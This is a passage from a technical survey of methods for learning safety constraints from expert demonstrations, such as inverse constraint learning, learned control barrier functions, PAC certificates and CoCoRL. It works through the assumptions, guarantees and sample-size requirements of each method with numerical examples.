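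However, none of the theorems in the three papers bounds the number of demonstrations needed to prove a given share of the space safe. Such a bound would need a further assumption, for example that the demonstrations densely cover a region or that the tasks come from a fixed distribution.

The proofs also depend on the demonstrator being optimal. Suppose the four lanes are known to be safe, and a careless demonstrator travels from (3, 1) to (7, 1) by way of row 3, taking eight moves instead of four. The program wrongly infers that something blocks the direct route. It places the single rectangle in columns 4 to 6 of the bottom two rows and marks every other cell safe, including the stairwell. A necessary detour around the stairwell would reveal the mistake, because no single rectangle explains both detours. The parametric method can handle such conflicts by dropping as few of the supposedly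 unsafe trajectories as possible, but the ones it drops may really be unsafe.

The guarantee holds again if the demonstrator's carelessness has a known limit. If demonstrations cost at most 1 + α times the optimum, the robot counts a trajectory as unsafe only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + α. The careless detour costs twice the optimum, so α must be at least 1, and only routes of fewer than four moves would count as unsafe. No such routes exist, so the robot infers nothing false from the careless detour, but it also learns nothing from the genuine eight-move detour. In a test with human drivers, Chou and colleagues treated every trajectory below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe.

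The guarantee also holds only if the formula can describe the true constraint. If the floor had a second stairwell that no detour had revealed, it would be among the 55 cells that the robot "proved" safe. Chou and colleagues show that allowing more boxes than necessary preserves the guarantee but may shrink the proved sets, while allowing too few makes the guarantee invalid. The number of boxes needed cannot be capped from the data, because a hazard may exist that no demonstration has revealed. In practice, Chou and colleagues add boxes until the formula fits the data. In one test on the U-shaped obstacle, two boxes fitted the first two demonstrations, and the method wrongly labelled some safe states unsafe. The third demonstration required a third box, which removed the error.

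Grids and time steps are approximations. Let R be the radius of the smallest ball that can hold the largest grid cell, and let D be the greatest distance between two points on any sampled unsafe stretch. The theorems give the following limits.

| Representation | Where the states labelled unsafe must lie |
|---|---|
| Grid in discrete time, each cell entirely safe or entirely unsafe | inside the true unsafe set |
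| Grid in discrete time, some cells mixed | within R of it |
| Grid in continuous time, coarse time samples, some cells mixed | within D + R of it |
| Known formula in discrete time | inside the true unsafe set |
| Known formula in continuous time, sampled at intervals | within D of it |

The limits can be very loose. In an experiment with a simulated car, D + R was 8.2 on a map about eight units wide.

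All these distances concern safe states that the method calls unsafe. The method can also call unsafe states safe, which is more dangerous. On a grid, it counts a visited cell as entirely safe even if part of the cell is unsafe. In discrete time, the guarantee covers only the sampled positions, and straight lines between these positions would cross an obstacle in some of the experiments' demonstrations.

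For a known formula in continuous time, the 2019 papers state that the set proved safe lies inside the true safe set. Their proof reuses the discrete-time argument, which requires the true constraint to satisfy every condition in the program. The true constraint can violate a condition if a lower-cost trajectory crosses the obstacle between two samples. The program may then mark a harmless state as unsafe and the real obstacle as safe, as it did after the careless detour.

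### A probability over constraints

A designer who cannot supply a formula can use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Chou and co-authors introduced such a method in 2022, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) summarises how it learns. A state x is safe when g(x) ≤ 0, where g is an unknown function. Each demonstration need only be locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it without breaking a constraint.

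The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions imply that if a small shift of a locally optimal trajectory would lower its cost, some constraint must block the shift. If no known constraint does, the unknown one must be active there, so g is zero at that state. The conditions also give an estimate of the direction in which g increases. The Gaussian process fits these values and directions and returns a mean and a variance for g at every other state. A demonstration that never touches the unknown constraint adds no data.

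A planner can then impose a chance constraint, which keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen limit. For example, if g has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at some state, the probability that g is positive there is 2.3%. This probability measures uncertainty about the true constraint, given the data and prior assumptions about how smoothly g varies.

The 2.3% is only as reliable as the prior. If g is much less smooth than the prior assumes, a narrow hazard between two well-explored stretches of boundary may receive almost no probability. The 2.3% also differs from the accident probability p in the first section, because when the dynamics are deterministic, a fixed plan is either safe on every run or unsafe on every run. It differs from δ as well, which limits how often unlucky data mislead the learner, whatever the true constraint may be.

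### Fewer demonstrations and unknown dynamics

Only contact with the constraint is informative, so it makes sense to request demonstrations that will touch it. Qiu and colleagues draw several plausible constraint functions from the Gaussian process and find the point on each one's boundary where the process has the highest uncertainty. They then choose a start and a goal such that an efficient path between them is likely to touch that point, request a demonstration, and refit the process.

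In experiments on a simulated unicycle, a simulated quadcopter and a real seven-joint arm, the algorithm recovered the constraints more accurately than a baseline that chose tasks at random. The paper's stated contributions are the algorithm and its evaluation, not a bound on the number of demonstrations.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. The method fits a model of the dynamics to safe demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby behaviour that would earn more reward, so no system has to carry out unsafe behaviour. A neural network learns to classify the generated behaviour as unsafe, while optimality conditions keep the network consistent with the demonstrations. In simulations, the method recovered constraints better, led to safer behaviour and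 used less data than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. Its theory covers how errors in the learned dynamics distort the recovered constraint, so the saving in data is again an experimental result.

Learned dynamics also make the constraint inference less reliable. A trajectory that does better on the task objective than the demonstration is evidence of a hidden constraint only if the real system could have followed it. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can take a tighter turn, the method may attribute a detour to a constraint when the car's steering limits caused it. Such errors are most likely away from the demonstrations, where the model has no data and the method has to generate its alternative trajectories.

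## Barrier functions fitted to densely sampled expert trajectories

In the motion-planning proofs, a discrete-time guarantee covers only the sampled positions, and a trajectory may cross an obstacle between two of them. A barrier function can rule out such crossings by limiting how fast a system may approach danger at every instant. Robey and colleagues fit such a function to an expert's safe trajectories and give conditions under which it keeps the system safe for all time. The conditions require samples throughout a region of the state space, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

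### What a control barrier function does

Suppose a system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is its state, ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the control, and f and g are known. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state. The certified region C consists of the states where h is zero or positive. At every state in C and slightly beyond it, at least one permitted control must satisfy

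⟨∇h(x), f(x) + g(x)u⟩ ≥ −κ(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, and κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. On the edge of C, where h = 0, some control must therefore stop h from falling. Inside C, h may fall, but the allowed rate shrinks as h approaches 0.

Suppose the delivery robot can change its speed instantly, h is its distance from a wall in metres, and κ(h) = h. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is two metres from the wall, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. The distance then shrinks no faster than e^(−t), so it never reaches zero. A heavy robot that needs time to brake can't use this function, because at high speed it can't slow down quickly enough. Its barrier function has to depend on speed as well as distance.

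For a given state, the condition is linear in u, so a small optimization program, called a safety filter, can find the control that meets the condition and is closest to the one a planner proposes. The planner can pursue goals that nobody demonstrated, and the filter changes its controls only when they would violate the condition. The proof that the system stays in C also requires the filtered control to vary smoothly with the state.

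### From samples to a whole region

The data are states xᵢ, each with the control uᵢ that the expert used there. Robey and colleagues draw a ball of radius ε around each state and call the union of the balls, without its edge, D. In this section ε is a distance. They assume that D contains no unsafe state, so experts must stay at least ε away from every hazard. This assumption replaces the known class of safe regions that the closure needed. A designer who knows the hazards can satisfy it by shrinking ε or dropping samples too close to a hazard, but a designer who has to infer the hazards can't check it.

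Next, they surround D with a thin layer and treat the whole layer as unsafe, although much of it may be harmless. A computer fills the layer with artificial points so that every place in it lies within a distance ε̄ of one. Nobody has to visit these points or supply controls for them. An optimizer then looks for a smooth function h that satisfies three kinds of condition:

- h(xᵢ) ≥ γ_safe at expert states far enough from the layer
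- h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the artificial points
- q(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≥ γ_dyn at all expert states, where q(x, u) = ⟨∇h(x), f(x) + g(x)u⟩ + κ(h(x))

The three margins γ are positive. They leave room for h and q to change between samples. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most it can change per unit of distance, and L_h and L_q are these constants near the samples. Theorem 3.4 adds three requirements:

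ε ≤ γ_safe/L_h,  ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L_h,  ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q

If they hold, h is a valid control barrier function on D. The certified region C lies inside D and contains the ball around every expert state that had to satisfy the γ_safe condition.

The step of the proof that uses the expert's controls is short. Take any state x in D. Some expert state xᵢ lies within ε of it. If the robot applies the expert's control uᵢ at x, then

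q(x, uᵢ) ≥ q(xᵢ, uᵢ) − L_q‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ γ_dyn − L_q ε ≥ 0

The control recorded at the nearest sample therefore also satisfies the barrier condition at x. The same argument applied to h shows that h is negative throughout the layer and non-negative in the balls around the inner expert states. The conclusion has no δ because it holds at every state of D, not just most of them.

The theorem exempts expert states near the layer from the γ_safe condition, because h can fall from one margin to the other only over a distance of at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h. This exemption means that one demonstration can be too few. Suppose the only data come from a single straight run on a flat floor. The ball around each sample reaches the edge of D, where h has to be negative. If the sample had to satisfy the γ_safe condition, h would be non-negative throughout its ball, including at that edge. Every sample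 must therefore be exempt, and the theorem guarantees no certified region. The condition can apply to a sample only if its neighbours' balls enclose its own on all sides, so the demonstrations have to fill a region with as many dimensions as the state space.

Experts should also show how to recover, because a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane provides no example of a safe control near its edge. Steering more directly away from the edge increases q without making h steeper.

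### A worked example in the plane

Robey and colleagues tested the theorem on a system with two state variables, each of which must stay at or below 1. The expert drove around three circles with radii of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33. Other runs started closer to the centre or further out and headed towards these circles. The artificial unsafe points lay on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. Dividing each margin by the matching spacing gives the steepest slope the theorem permits.

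| Function and place | Margin | Spacing | Steepest permitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| h near the inner expert states | 0.1 | 0.01666 | 6.0 |
| h in the unsafe layer | 0.3 | 0.0333 | just under 9.0 |
| q near all expert states | 0.01 | 0.01666 | 0.6 |

The slope of h also has a lower limit. Between the expert circles and the nearest unsafe circle, h has to fall by 0.4 over a distance of about 0.167, so its average slope there must be at least 2.4. A suitable h can exist at the current sample spacing, but if the expert samples were three times as far apart, the slope near them could be at most 2.0, which is too low. Multiplying h by ten would not help, because it would multiply the slopes as well as the margins.

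The fitted function certified a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, which covers 53% of the area of D. Most of the true safe set lies outside this ring. The disc in the middle is also safe, but it is excluded because the method placed artificial unsafe points there. For such enclosed areas, Robey and colleagues propose that the designer can leave out the artificial points if every path from a known safe area to danger passes through C. The barrier function will then stop the system on its way out.

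They then checked the three slope requirements at every sample, and all held. They used the gradients of h and q at the samples, but the theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere within the surrounding ball, which may be larger. The check is therefore strong evidence that the conditions hold, but not quite a proof.

### Exponential growth with dimension

A net with spacing ε over a region of diameter r in d dimensions needs on the order of (r/ε)ᵈ samples. In the planar example, r/ε is about 56, which gives roughly 3,100 points. The same ratio in six dimensions would give about 31 billion.

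The complexity of the constraint affects the number of samples needed through the slopes. A safe region with finer detail needs a function that rises and falls over shorter distances. If the slopes double while the margins stay the same, the sample spacing has to halve, which takes four times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

Robey and colleagues point out that experts concentrate on a small part of the state space, which reduces r. This shrinks the base of the power but not the exponent, d. Reducing d has a much larger effect. Their second test involved two aircraft that must stay at least 0.5 apart. Its state has six variables: two planar coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. Collisions depend only on the aircraft's relative position and the difference in their headings, which together take three numbers. With a ratio of 30, a net over those three would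 have 27,000 points.

In the aircraft test, an automatic controller with a hand-derived barrier function generated expert runs from 400 random starting conditions. Human players of a browser game supplied a second dataset. Robey and colleagues fitted a neural network to each dataset and sent the aircraft towards each other from various positions on a circle. The learned functions kept the aircraft apart in every run.

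These runs do not show that the theorem applied. For it to apply at a ratio of 30, each of the 400 expert runs would have to supply about 1.8 million well-placed states. Robey and colleagues report neither the sample spacing nor the network's slopes. They trained the network with penalties for violating the conditions, which do not guarantee that it meets them even at the samples. Checking q would have required a bound on how fast the network's gradient changes, and the only general method they knew was to estimate that bound by sampling afterwards. The unsafe training points came from the known collision zone, so the network did not have to infer the constraint from the demonstrations.

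An evenly spaced net also uses more samples than necessary where the system moves firmly away from danger. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) use the samples as the corners of triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and make the barrier function linear on each one. Larger triangles require a larger margin at their corners, so the triangles can be large where the margin is large. They report that this requires less dense data than a net. However, their examples are all two-dimensional, and the triangles must still fill the region.

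### Imperfect models and measurements

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption that the designer knows the dynamics and the state exactly. The designer supplies a model of each and a guaranteed limit on its error. The barrier condition then subtracts the worst effect these errors could have on h, so the expert's controls must satisfy the usual condition with a margin.

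Measurement error also uses up part of the permitted spacing. If Δ is the largest error in the estimated state and the measurements neither stretch nor shrink distances, the last requirement of the theorem becomes

ε + Δ ≤ γ_dyn/L_q

Suppose the right side is 0.01666, as in the planar example at its steepest permitted slope. An error of 0.01 leaves a spacing of 0.00666, which is 2.5 times finer than with no error. In six dimensions, that spacing takes about 240 times as many samples. If the error exceeds 0.01666, no number of demonstrations is enough.

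Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. They described the car by four variables, including its distance from the lane's centre line and its heading relative to the lane, so that data from one stretch of road would apply to others. One version of the controller received the values of these variables, and another estimated the distance from dashboard camera images. They used an algorithm to find expert states near the edge of the data and relabel them as unsafe, instead of generating an unsafe layer. The algorithm relabelled 40% of the expert states.

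For the camera version, they set γ_dyn to 0.01 and assumed an error limit of 0.1. The requirement can then hold only if q changes by less than 0.1 per unit of distance between states, however densely the expert's data cover the road. Their procedure adjusts the settings until the learned function meets the conditions "satisfactorily", and they concede that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice. The version with known variables collided once on a course that supplied no training data. The driving results are therefore evidence that the controller often works, but the guarantee applies only if the designer can establish the error limits and slopes.

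### Random samples in place of a net

A net needs many samples because it has to rule out a violation at every state. Far fewer random samples are enough to show that violations are rare. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) keeps the three margins but sets them by conformal prediction, which uses a trained network's errors on held-out samples to bound its errors on new ones. If a network violates a condition on more than 1% of a region, the probability that it satisfies the condition at all of 688 independent random samples is less than 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.1%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the size of the network. It applies only to the network that was tested, so each round of retraining needs new samples.

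The calculation changes if the designer uses the same samples to choose a function and to test it. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for systems that move in discrete steps under random disturbances. The designer knows the safe set but not the dynamics or the distribution of the disturbances. Each sample pairs a random state in the safe set with the state that follows it.

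Their barrier function h is negative outside the safe set and non-negative inside. At each sample, its value at the next state must be at least a fixed fraction of its value at the current one, which implies that the next state is safe. The procedure issues a certificate only if some h in the chosen class meets this condition at all N samples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, an issued certificate is correct in the sense that the system violates the condition at a new random state with a probability of at most α, provided that

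N ≥ (5/α)(ln(4/δ) + vc · ln(40/α))

Here vc is the VC dimension of the class of possible violation rules, one for each candidate h. A richer class requires more samples because it is more likely to contain a function that fits them by chance. With α = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and a VC dimension of 10, both logarithms equal ln 4,000, or 8.29, and N is 500 × 11 × 8.29, or about 45,600. Raising the VC dimension to 20 increases N to about 87,000, while reducing δ tenfold adds only about 1,150.

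If h is a weighted sum of fixed terms, a smaller bound of (2/α)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1) samples applies, where m is the number of weights. With nine weights, this gives about 3,400 samples. Wu and colleagues point out that neither bound depends explicitly on the number of state variables. In their experiments, however, m doubled with each additional variable, from 4 weights for two variables to 128 for seven. At the stricter settings used in these experiments, N rose from 15,053 to 114,253. N still grows exponentially, but far more slowly than the size of a net.

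Even these numbers are larger than necessary for one-step safety alone. The class always includes the function that is zero on the safe set, and this function meets the condition whenever the next state is safe. The procedure therefore issues a certificate exactly when none of the sampled steps leaves the safe set. Counting these exits directly is a single fixed test, so 688 samples are enough to support the same claim about the next step. The larger sample also supports a claim about how the fitted h changes from step to step.

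The certificate weakens over a long horizon. If each step carried an independent risk of 1%, the system would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. The chance can be lower in practice, because the 1% applies to a state drawn at random from the whole safe set, and after the first step the system no longer visits states in those proportions. Every trajectory may drift into the same 1% of the safe set and leave the set from there. Wu and colleagues propose reapplying the certificate at each step, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the safety of every trajectory.

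A guarantee for the whole run needs a limit on such drift. Suppose the system is never more likely to be in any part of the safe set than it would be under a uniform distribution. Setting α to 0.0005 then keeps the summed risk over 100 steps to at most 5%, but raises the formula's requirement to about 1.2 million samples. If some parts can become K times as likely as under a uniform distribution, α has to be K times smaller still. The net avoids this problem because it establishes the barrier condition at every state the system can reach from C.

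The source of the samples also matters. Wu and colleagues draw states uniformly from the safe set, including states near its edge, where experts rarely go. Their proofs hold for any distribution, so a designer could use independent samples from an expert's runs, but the 1% would then apply only to the states and controls in such runs.

### Neural barrier functions without a proof

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) has neither the net nor the guarantee. The learner knows the dynamics and has a reference controller that pursues the goal without regard to safety. Yang and Sibai train a classifier to distinguish the expert's states from those the learner's own policy visits, using a form of multi-task inverse constraint learning, which infers one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. The classifier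 then labels simulated states as safe or unsafe, and they train a neural barrier function on these labels.

They compared the result with the 2021 method and with a barrier function trained on true safety labels. Each cell gives the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task (state variables) | Inferred labels | 2021 method | True labels |
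|---|---|---|---|
| Simple planar robot (2) | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 0.2 / 99.8 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with limited steering (3) | 1.8 / 97.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor (6) | 17.1 / 77.2 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learner had 150 demonstrations for the planar robot, 100 for the car and 60 for the quadrotor. Each run had at most 300 time steps, so the quadrotor data contain at most 18,000 states. An evenly spaced grid of 18,000 points in six dimensions would have about five points along each side. Data this sparse are unlikely to meet the density requirement of the 2021 method's theorem, so the method's poor results on the quadrotor are not evidence against the theorem.

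The inferred labels do much better with the same data, partly because the reference controller shows where the expert would have gone without the constraint. On the first three tasks, around a hundred demonstrations were enough to keep collisions below 2%. These rates apply to starting positions like those in the tests and do not bound the risk elsewhere. They also depend on the score above which the classifier labels a state unsafe, which Yang and Sibai chose separately for each task. They found that a poor choice can make the results much worse.

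The quadrotor collided in 17.1% of runs with the inferred constraint and 1.5% with true labels, so most of the collisions come from mistakes in the inferred constraint. Some come from a shortcut that speeds up training by trying out a coarse grid of controls. Without the shortcut, training took about 25% longer and the collision rate fell to 9.3%, which is still about six times the rate with true labels.

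## Mixing demonstrated policies when the rewards are unknown (CoCoRL)

The motion-planning proofs that rely on detours require the learner to know what the demonstrators were trying to minimise, which recordings of ordinary behaviour rarely include. On a highway, one driver may be in a hurry and another trying to save fuel, but the recordings do not show which is which. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), work on learning constraints usually assumes either a known task reward or separate kinds of feedback for the task and for safety. A learner could try to infer the rewards and constraints together, but Liu and colleagues warn that this makes the ambiguity much worse.

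Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), starts from k demonstrated policies that all respect the same unknown cumulative constraints. It allows any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrators' feature expectations. The demonstrators may have different goals and even be bad at reaching them, as long as their policies are safe.

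### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

Let f(s, a) be the list of d features measured at each step, each between 0 and 1, and let f(π) be the feature expectations of a policy π. Every unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, c_j(s, a) = φ_j · f(s, a). Discounting and averaging preserve sums, so J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π). Now suppose that

f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λ_k f(π_k)

where π₁ to π_k are the demonstrated policies and the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

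J_j(π) = λ₁J_j(π₁) + … + λ_k J_j(π_k) ≤ λ₁ξ_j + … + λ_k ξ_j = ξ_j

The new policy therefore satisfies every constraint. Because the costs are linear, the safe policies form a convex set in the space of feature expectations. The learned safe set is the convex hull of the demonstrations in that space. Using the hull of safe states instead would require assuming that the safe region is convex. The proof does not use the values of φ_j and ξ_j or the rewards.

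The simplest way to implement a mixture is to draw one demonstrator at the start, with probabilities λ, and follow that demonstrator's policy for the whole run. Any other policy with the same feature expectations is equally safe.

Suppose the delivery robot has two features, "on the stairs" and "on the crossing". One demonstrator always takes the heads route and has feature expectations (0, 0). Another flips the coin and has (0, 0.295). The hull contains every policy that never enters the stairwell and has an expected crossing total of at most 0.295, which is just below the true threshold of 0.3. The robot can therefore deliver to (2, 5), a cell that neither demonstrator has visited.

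If the features were the 400 occupancy entries, the hull would contain only mixtures of the two demonstrated policies and would exclude (2, 5). The short list of features allows more policies because the designer has guaranteed that nothing else on the floor matters.

The discounted totals of the features must also capture the hazard. Suppose the only feature is speed, and two demonstrators drive at a steady 30 and 50 km/h. A car that alternates between 0 and 80 km/h has a discounted speed total between theirs, so the hull includes it, even if 80 km/h is illegal. Whether a car exceeds the limit is not a weighted multiple of its speed, so the designer would need a feature that equals 1 above the limit, or one feature for each band of speeds, to exclude this car. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls CoCoRL unsuitable for its own test environments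 because the method builds its safe set from feature expectations.

With suitable features, the hull can preserve a hard constraint. If a cost is never negative and every demonstrator's expected total cost is zero, then every mixture's expected total is also zero, so no run incurs the cost.

### New rewards and new dynamics

Since the proof doesn't involve rewards, the same hull can be used for a task that nobody demonstrated. Each of the hull's flat sides gives a linear inequality on feature expectations. A planner can use these inequalities as the constraints of an ordinary CMDP and maximise the new reward.

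The constraints also transfer to an environment with different dynamics if the costs are still the same weighted sums of the same features and the thresholds and discount factor are unchanged. The region of permitted feature expectations transfers, rather than the demonstrators' behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator drove along column 3, right beside the stairwell, on a floor where the wheels never slip. On a polished floor, the same moves sometimes end on the stairs, so the same policy now has a positive stairwell total and falls outside the hull, and the planner has to find a route farther from the stairwell.

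There may be no such route. If the wheels can slip so far that every useful policy has some chance of ending up on the stairs, the hull may exclude all those policies. The planner also has to know or estimate the feature expectations of its own policy in the new environment, since it cannot get them from the demonstrations.

### Why a single inferred reward can be unsafe

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that running IRL on safe demonstrations can fail to capture the constraints, no matter which reward it returns.

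For example, suppose a robot must leave a room through one of two doors on its first move. People use both doors, so a separate constraint for each door limits the robot to at most 0.6 expected passages. A robot that always uses the same door passes through it once and breaks that door's constraint, while a robot that chooses each door with equal probability has 0.5 expected passages through each and is safe. Every safe policy here is random, but a decision problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the inferred reward favours one door, the robot always uses that door. If it favours neither, always using one door is as optimal as choosing at random, and a planner may return any of these policies.

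A second result is that, even when the learner knows the rewards, there may be no single penalty for unsafe behaviour that makes every customer's best safe policy optimal. Suppose a shortcut over a crossing has a cost of 1 and the threshold on expected cost is 0.3. One customer gains 1 from the shortcut and another gains 5, so the best safe policy for each is to take it on 30% of runs. If a penalty replaces the constraint, taking the shortcut on only some runs is optimal only when the penalty equals the gain. The first customer needs a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 5, so no single penalty makes both policies optimal. With a penalty of 1, the second customer's robot takes the shortcut every time, and its expected cost is 1, more than three times the threshold.

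Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that this result does not apply to their method, because it scales the learned constraint differently for each task. Their method requires knowing each task's reward and a class of constraints that contains the true one.

### Do mixtures only replay the experts?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant, but object that a learner forced to "simply replay previous expert behavior" cannot generalise and may do very badly on a new task. Liu and colleagues repeat the objection, describing the hull as a worst-case constraint because it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. Most other methods are less restrictive. Papadopoulos and Vouros write that inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually looks for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely.

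The objection is correct when the features are the occupancy entries. With a shorter feature list it is too strong, since the robot that delivers to (2, 5) isn't replaying any demonstrator. But the learned set can still be strangely small. If two demonstrators have crossing totals of 0.1 and 0.295, a policy that never touches the crossing lies outside the hull, and CoCoRL rejects it.

The reply is a corollary of Lindner and colleagues, which states that the hull is maximal. If the feature expectations of a policy π lie outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstration is optimal and π is unsafe. This follows because a flat surface always separates a point from a convex hull that does not contain it. In symbols, there are weights φ and a number ξ such that

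φ · f(π_i) ≤ ξ for every demonstration,  but  φ · f(π) > ξ

Suppose φ and ξ define the only constraint, and every demonstrator's reward is zero everywhere. Then all safe policies are equally good, so each demonstration is optimal, but π breaks the constraint. The data cannot rule this case out. In the crossing example, this would be a rule that the robot must use the crossing at least a little.

A learner that allows policies outside the hull must therefore use more information, as Kim and colleagues do, or accept some risk. Even the much weaker assumption that no feature ever reduces a cost helps. If all weights φ are non-negative, a policy is also safe whenever some mixture has feature totals at least as high on every feature. The robot may then avoid the crossing altogether. This assumption is usually reasonable for features that mark dangerous events, and it removes much of the pessimism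 without more demonstrations.

### How many runs of each policy

Safety, accurate measurement and usefulness need different amounts of data, in different units. In the formulas below, n is the number of unknown constraints, and N = n^(d/2) is the order of magnitude Lindner and colleagues use for the number of vertices of the true safe set. The example uses d = 10, n = 3, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with k = 200 in the second row and β = 1 in the last.

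| Guarantee | Unit | Sufficient number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, with exact feature expectations | demonstrated policies | 1 | 1 |
| Every cost at most ξ + ε, with estimated feature expectations | trajectories per policy | d ln(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1 − γ)) | 47,000 |
| No policy regret, with optimal demonstrators | demonstrated policies | ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − δ/N) | 41,000 |
| No policy regret, with Boltzmann-rational demonstrators | demonstrated policies | ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − e^(−βd/(1−γ))) | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |

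The first row has no δ because the mixture proof holds for any set of safe demonstrations.

In practice, the learner estimates each demonstrator's features by averaging over a finite number of runs. Suppose these estimates overstate no demonstrator's cost by more than ε. If a policy matches a mixture of the estimates, its cost exceeds the same mixture of the true costs by at most ε, so it stays below ξ + ε. A mixture's error is never larger than the largest error among its policies, so the error bound only has to hold for the k policies and n costs, which is why nk appears inside the logarithm. With the example's values, nk/δ is 12,000 and its logarithm is 9.39, so the formula gives 93.9/0.002, or about 47,000 trajectories per policy and 9.4 million for all 200 policies.

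The factor d/(1 − γ) needs a closer look. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of a run lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then gives

ln(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1 − γ)²)

In the example, d and 1/(1 − γ) are both 10, so the two formulas agree. With fewer features, the published formula can give too few runs. Suppose there is a single feature, constraint and policy, and half of the runs incur a cost of 1 at every step while the other half incur none. The true expected cost is 5. The published formula gives about 1,500 runs, while Hoeffding's inequality gives about 15,000. The average of 1,500 runs is too high by more than 0.1 about 22% of the time, not 5%.

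An ε of 0.1 is also a loose limit for a serious hazard. Entering the stairwell for one step after 18 moves has a discounted cost of 0.15, so a robot could enter it on two runs out of three and stay within the tolerance. Reducing ε to 0.001 would multiply the number of runs needed by 10,000.

For hazards that never occur in the data, the same runs give a much tighter bound. If no demonstrator enters the stairwell in any of its 47,000 runs, then with 95% confidence each of the 200 policies enters it on fewer than one run in 5,000. The general formula gives a looser bound because it allows for costs that vary as much as possible from run to run.

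### The guaranteed hull

A designer who cannot tolerate any excess over ξ can use a smaller set, the guaranteed hull, which Lindner and colleagues describe in their appendix. Each demonstrator gets a confidence region that contains its true feature expectations with high probability, rather than a single estimate. Choosing one point from each region gives a possible hull, and the guaranteed hull is the intersection of all possible hulls. If every region contains its true point, the true hull is one of the possible hulls, so the guaranteed hull lies inside it and every policy in the guaranteed hull is exactly safe. The probability that some region misses its true point is δ.

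When all the regions have the same size and shape and each is centred on its estimate, the guaranteed hull is the estimated hull with a margin as wide as the error bound removed from every side. For example, with one feature, estimates of 0.1 and 0.5, and an error of at most 0.05, the guaranteed hull runs from 0.15 to 0.45.

This margin raises the number of demonstrations the learner needs. With two uncertain features, two demonstrations give a line segment, which has no width from which to remove a margin, so the guaranteed hull is empty. In d dimensions, the guaranteed hull is empty unless there are at least d + 1 policies that do not lie close to a common flat surface. With ten features, that means at least eleven policies. The learner cannot certify a new policy by its features until the hull is thicker than the errors, though it can always copy a single demonstrator safely.

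Hoeffding's inequality also bounds the number of runs needed to estimate the regions. About 56,000 runs per policy are enough to keep the error in each of ten features below 0.1 for all 200 policies at once, with 95% confidence. That is only slightly more than for ε-safety, so the main drawback of exact safety is the behaviour that the margin rules out.

### How many policies until nothing is lost

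The usefulness bound depends on the number of demonstrated policies and assumes that their feature expectations are known exactly. If the rewards are also weighted sums of the features, some best safe policy lies at a vertex of the true safe set. Lindner and colleagues assume that each demonstrator's reward is drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the new task's reward is drawn from the same one. Policy regret then arises only if no demonstrator has shown a vertex that is optimal for the new task.

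If a random reward selects vertex v with probability p_v, the chance that k demonstrators all miss v and the new task's reward selects it is p_v(1 − p_v)ᵏ. The proof keeps each of these terms below δ/N. The first factor is small enough when p_v is at most δ/N, and otherwise the second factor is small enough once k exceeds the number in the table. With n = 3 and d = 10, N is 3⁵ = 243, and k is about 41,000.

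The sum of these terms is the unseen probability mass, with vertices in place of cells, so the bound of Berend and Kontorovich applies and N/(eδ) policies are enough. That is about 1,800 policies, 23 times fewer. Berend and Kontorovich's worst case shows that no bound of this kind can be much lower for the same N. In both versions, δ is a probability over the dataset and the new reward together, so it isn't a confidence level for one particular dataset.

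#### The vertices that the bound leaves out

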